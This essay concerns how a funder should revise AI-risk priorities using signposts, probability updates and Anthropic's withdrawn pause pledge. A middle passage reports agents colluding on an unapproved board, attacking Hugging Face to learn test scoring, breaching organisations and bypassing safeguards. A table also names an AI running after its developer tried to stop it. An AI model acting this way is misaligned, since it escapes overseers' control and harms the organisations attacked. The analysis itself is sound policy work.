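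Delay also has a downside. If waiting a year for the 90% study made every grant a tenth less effective, the expected reduction would fall to 0.29 points even if the study were free. Cari Tuna of Coefficient Giving told Stanford PACS that the organisation identified lead poisoning as a possible cause to fund in 2019 but was slow to act, partly because it decided to wait for more data. She regrets this because lead irreversibly harms children's brains.

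Waiting can make action harder to justify. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compares AI rules with border closures in a pandemic, which work best before officials know much about the disease. Once the evidence is good, closing the border may achieve little. The fund could avoid part of this problem by starting the audits on a small scale and treating the first six months as the study.

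### Writing a signpost

Most plans include a review but don't say what evidence would change them. Kolt and colleagues found this in several prominent AI governance frameworks. For example, it is unclear what information would lead the European Union to add a system to the high-risk list in its AI Act. They don't think this is always a defect, because detailed rules can't anticipate everything. But a fund that doesn't specify what would change its plan can explain away almost any bad news.

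A usable signpost has a measure, a threshold, a date and an agreed response. The fund might write these:

| Measure | Threshold | Date | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI companies that have let outsiders audit a new model for secret loyalties | Fewer than two | 30 June 2027 | Move unspent audit money to research on openly available models |
| Everyone's total spending on preventing coups | $30 million | Every January | Divide new money between coups and biosecurity |
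| Confirmed cases of an AI system running for a week after its developer tried to stop it | One | Checked monthly | Re-estimate the risk of loss of control within 30 days, with an outside reviewer |

The threshold should come from the calculation behind the choice. For example, 30 million dollars is the point at which biosecurity becomes an equally good use of new money. The third response is only to estimate again, because a single case could have many causes. The fund should also name who checks each measure, preferably somebody whose salary doesn't depend on the answer.

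*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes a similar system for public bodies. Certain AI abilities or patterns of incidents would automatically trigger independent review, tighter access limits or suspension. Reviews every three or six months would include near misses and catch gradual changes that never trigger these responses. Nobody has tested the framework.

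### What the incidents of 2026 should change

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly acted outside the limits that developers had set. METR's August investigation of the attack on Hugging Face found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. It emerged in September that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards in training and hacked an Australian government website, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

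The incidents should raise estimates of the risk of loss of control. The size of the increase depends on how much more likely the incidents would be in a world heading for catastrophe than in a safe one. If they are 1.2 times as likely, the fund's 10% estimate rises to about 12%, and if they are twice as likely, it rises to 18%. Loss of control becomes a better target than coups at about 43%, or 31% in the survival calculation. The incidents would have to be about seven times as likely to raise the estimate to 43%, and about four times as likely to raise it to 31%.

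Ratios that high seem hard to defend. The agents in the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases were taking cybersecurity tests, so they were already trying to break into something. METR judged that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. That is a worrying way to pursue a score, but it is weak evidence that an AI system would try to gain lasting control of anything. Someone who was confident that agents would stay within their permitted scope should revise their view much more than someone who already expected them to stray.

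The incidents show that agents able to break into real companies already exist, so work on containing and detecting them is urgent whatever happens to AI research. The incidents are much weaker evidence about when AI will fully automate that research, because hacking a company and choosing a good research question require different abilities. The staff will need other evidence to estimate that date.

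The evidence on tractability is mixed. Misconfigured tests are an ordinary engineering failure, and better isolation and monitoring should prevent many of them. Researchers also now have real cases to study. However, some of the Anthropic breaches went undisclosed for months, and new cases emerged at OpenAI after the July attack. Developers may easily repair individual faults but still struggle to keep up with agents that find new ones.

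The response to an incident can also make a risk less neglected. In its October Budget, the British government announced an extra 120 million pounds for the AI Security Institute and 40 million for a unit to investigate incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Suppose that, in the fund's example, governments' reactions raised other people's spending on loss of control from 200 to 300 million dollars, while the estimated risk rose from 10% to 12%. The ratio of risk to spending would fall from 0.05 to 0.04, so the fund's next dollar would do less to reduce the risk, even though the risk had grown.

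techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) lists 165 million pounds for biosecurity in the same Budget, although the agent incidents have almost no bearing on whether a novice could make a pathogen. The incidents also barely change the chance of a coup, and they can't determine how the staff should weigh deaths against permanent losses.

### A trigger that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company will have in place as its models become more capable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. It relies instead on safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

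The company's reason was that rivals could continue if it stopped alone. Mengesha and colleagues note that any slowdown now depends on rivals taking verifiable measures. This is at least consistent with the company's later support for pacing AI development jointly.

Critics say the change shows that voluntary triggers are worth little. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a firm with duties to its shareholders can't bear the cost of stopping alone, and that commercial pressure tends to override voluntary restraint unless somebody else can verify and enforce it. Developers also set different thresholds, and outsiders can't reliably confirm whether a company has crossed one.

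A promise that a company wouldn't keep is worse than an honest statement that it won't pause alone, because other people may rely on the promise. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge, so it could have written the condition about rivals into the policy from the start. The company had become less willing to accept the drawbacks of pausing, even though the danger that the trigger was meant to address was no smaller.

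Anyone who had counted on the pledge should have revised their plans in February. If the fund had assumed that one leading developer would stop when its safeguards fell short, it should have dropped that assumption and perhaps raised its estimate of the risk. Anyone using a signpost that depends on another organisation's promise needs a second signpost in case the promise is withdrawn.

### Signs of poor revision

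A budget that changes with each new incident is a bad sign. Which incidents reach the news depends on who was testing, who disclosed the result and what else happened that week. Staff can ask whether they would make the same change if they had read about the incident in a technical report a year later. They can also leave most incidents for the next scheduled review and make emergency decisions only when delay would do harm.

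The opposite mistake is never dropping a target. Grantees depend on the money, employees have built careers around the subject, and people can always find a reason to continue for another year. Mengesha and colleagues observe that the American planning scenarios from the mid-2000s kept shaping the list of capabilities long after the threats had changed. If a list of priorities has only grown in five years, its owners probably haven't been choosing between them. A fund can set an end date for every programme and ask whether it would start the programme today.

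Changes to a threshold that has just been reached are harder to judge, because some are justified. Coefficient Giving notes that METR is struggling to keep measuring how long a task AI can complete, because the newest systems can do nearly all of its test tasks. A signpost tied to that measure would need a different measure. A change is suspicious when the measure still works and only the response has become expensive. The fund can protect itself by keeping dated copies of its signposts and requiring an outside reviewer to approve any change. Unless the measure has failed, the old threshold should still apply to the reading that prompted the request for a change.
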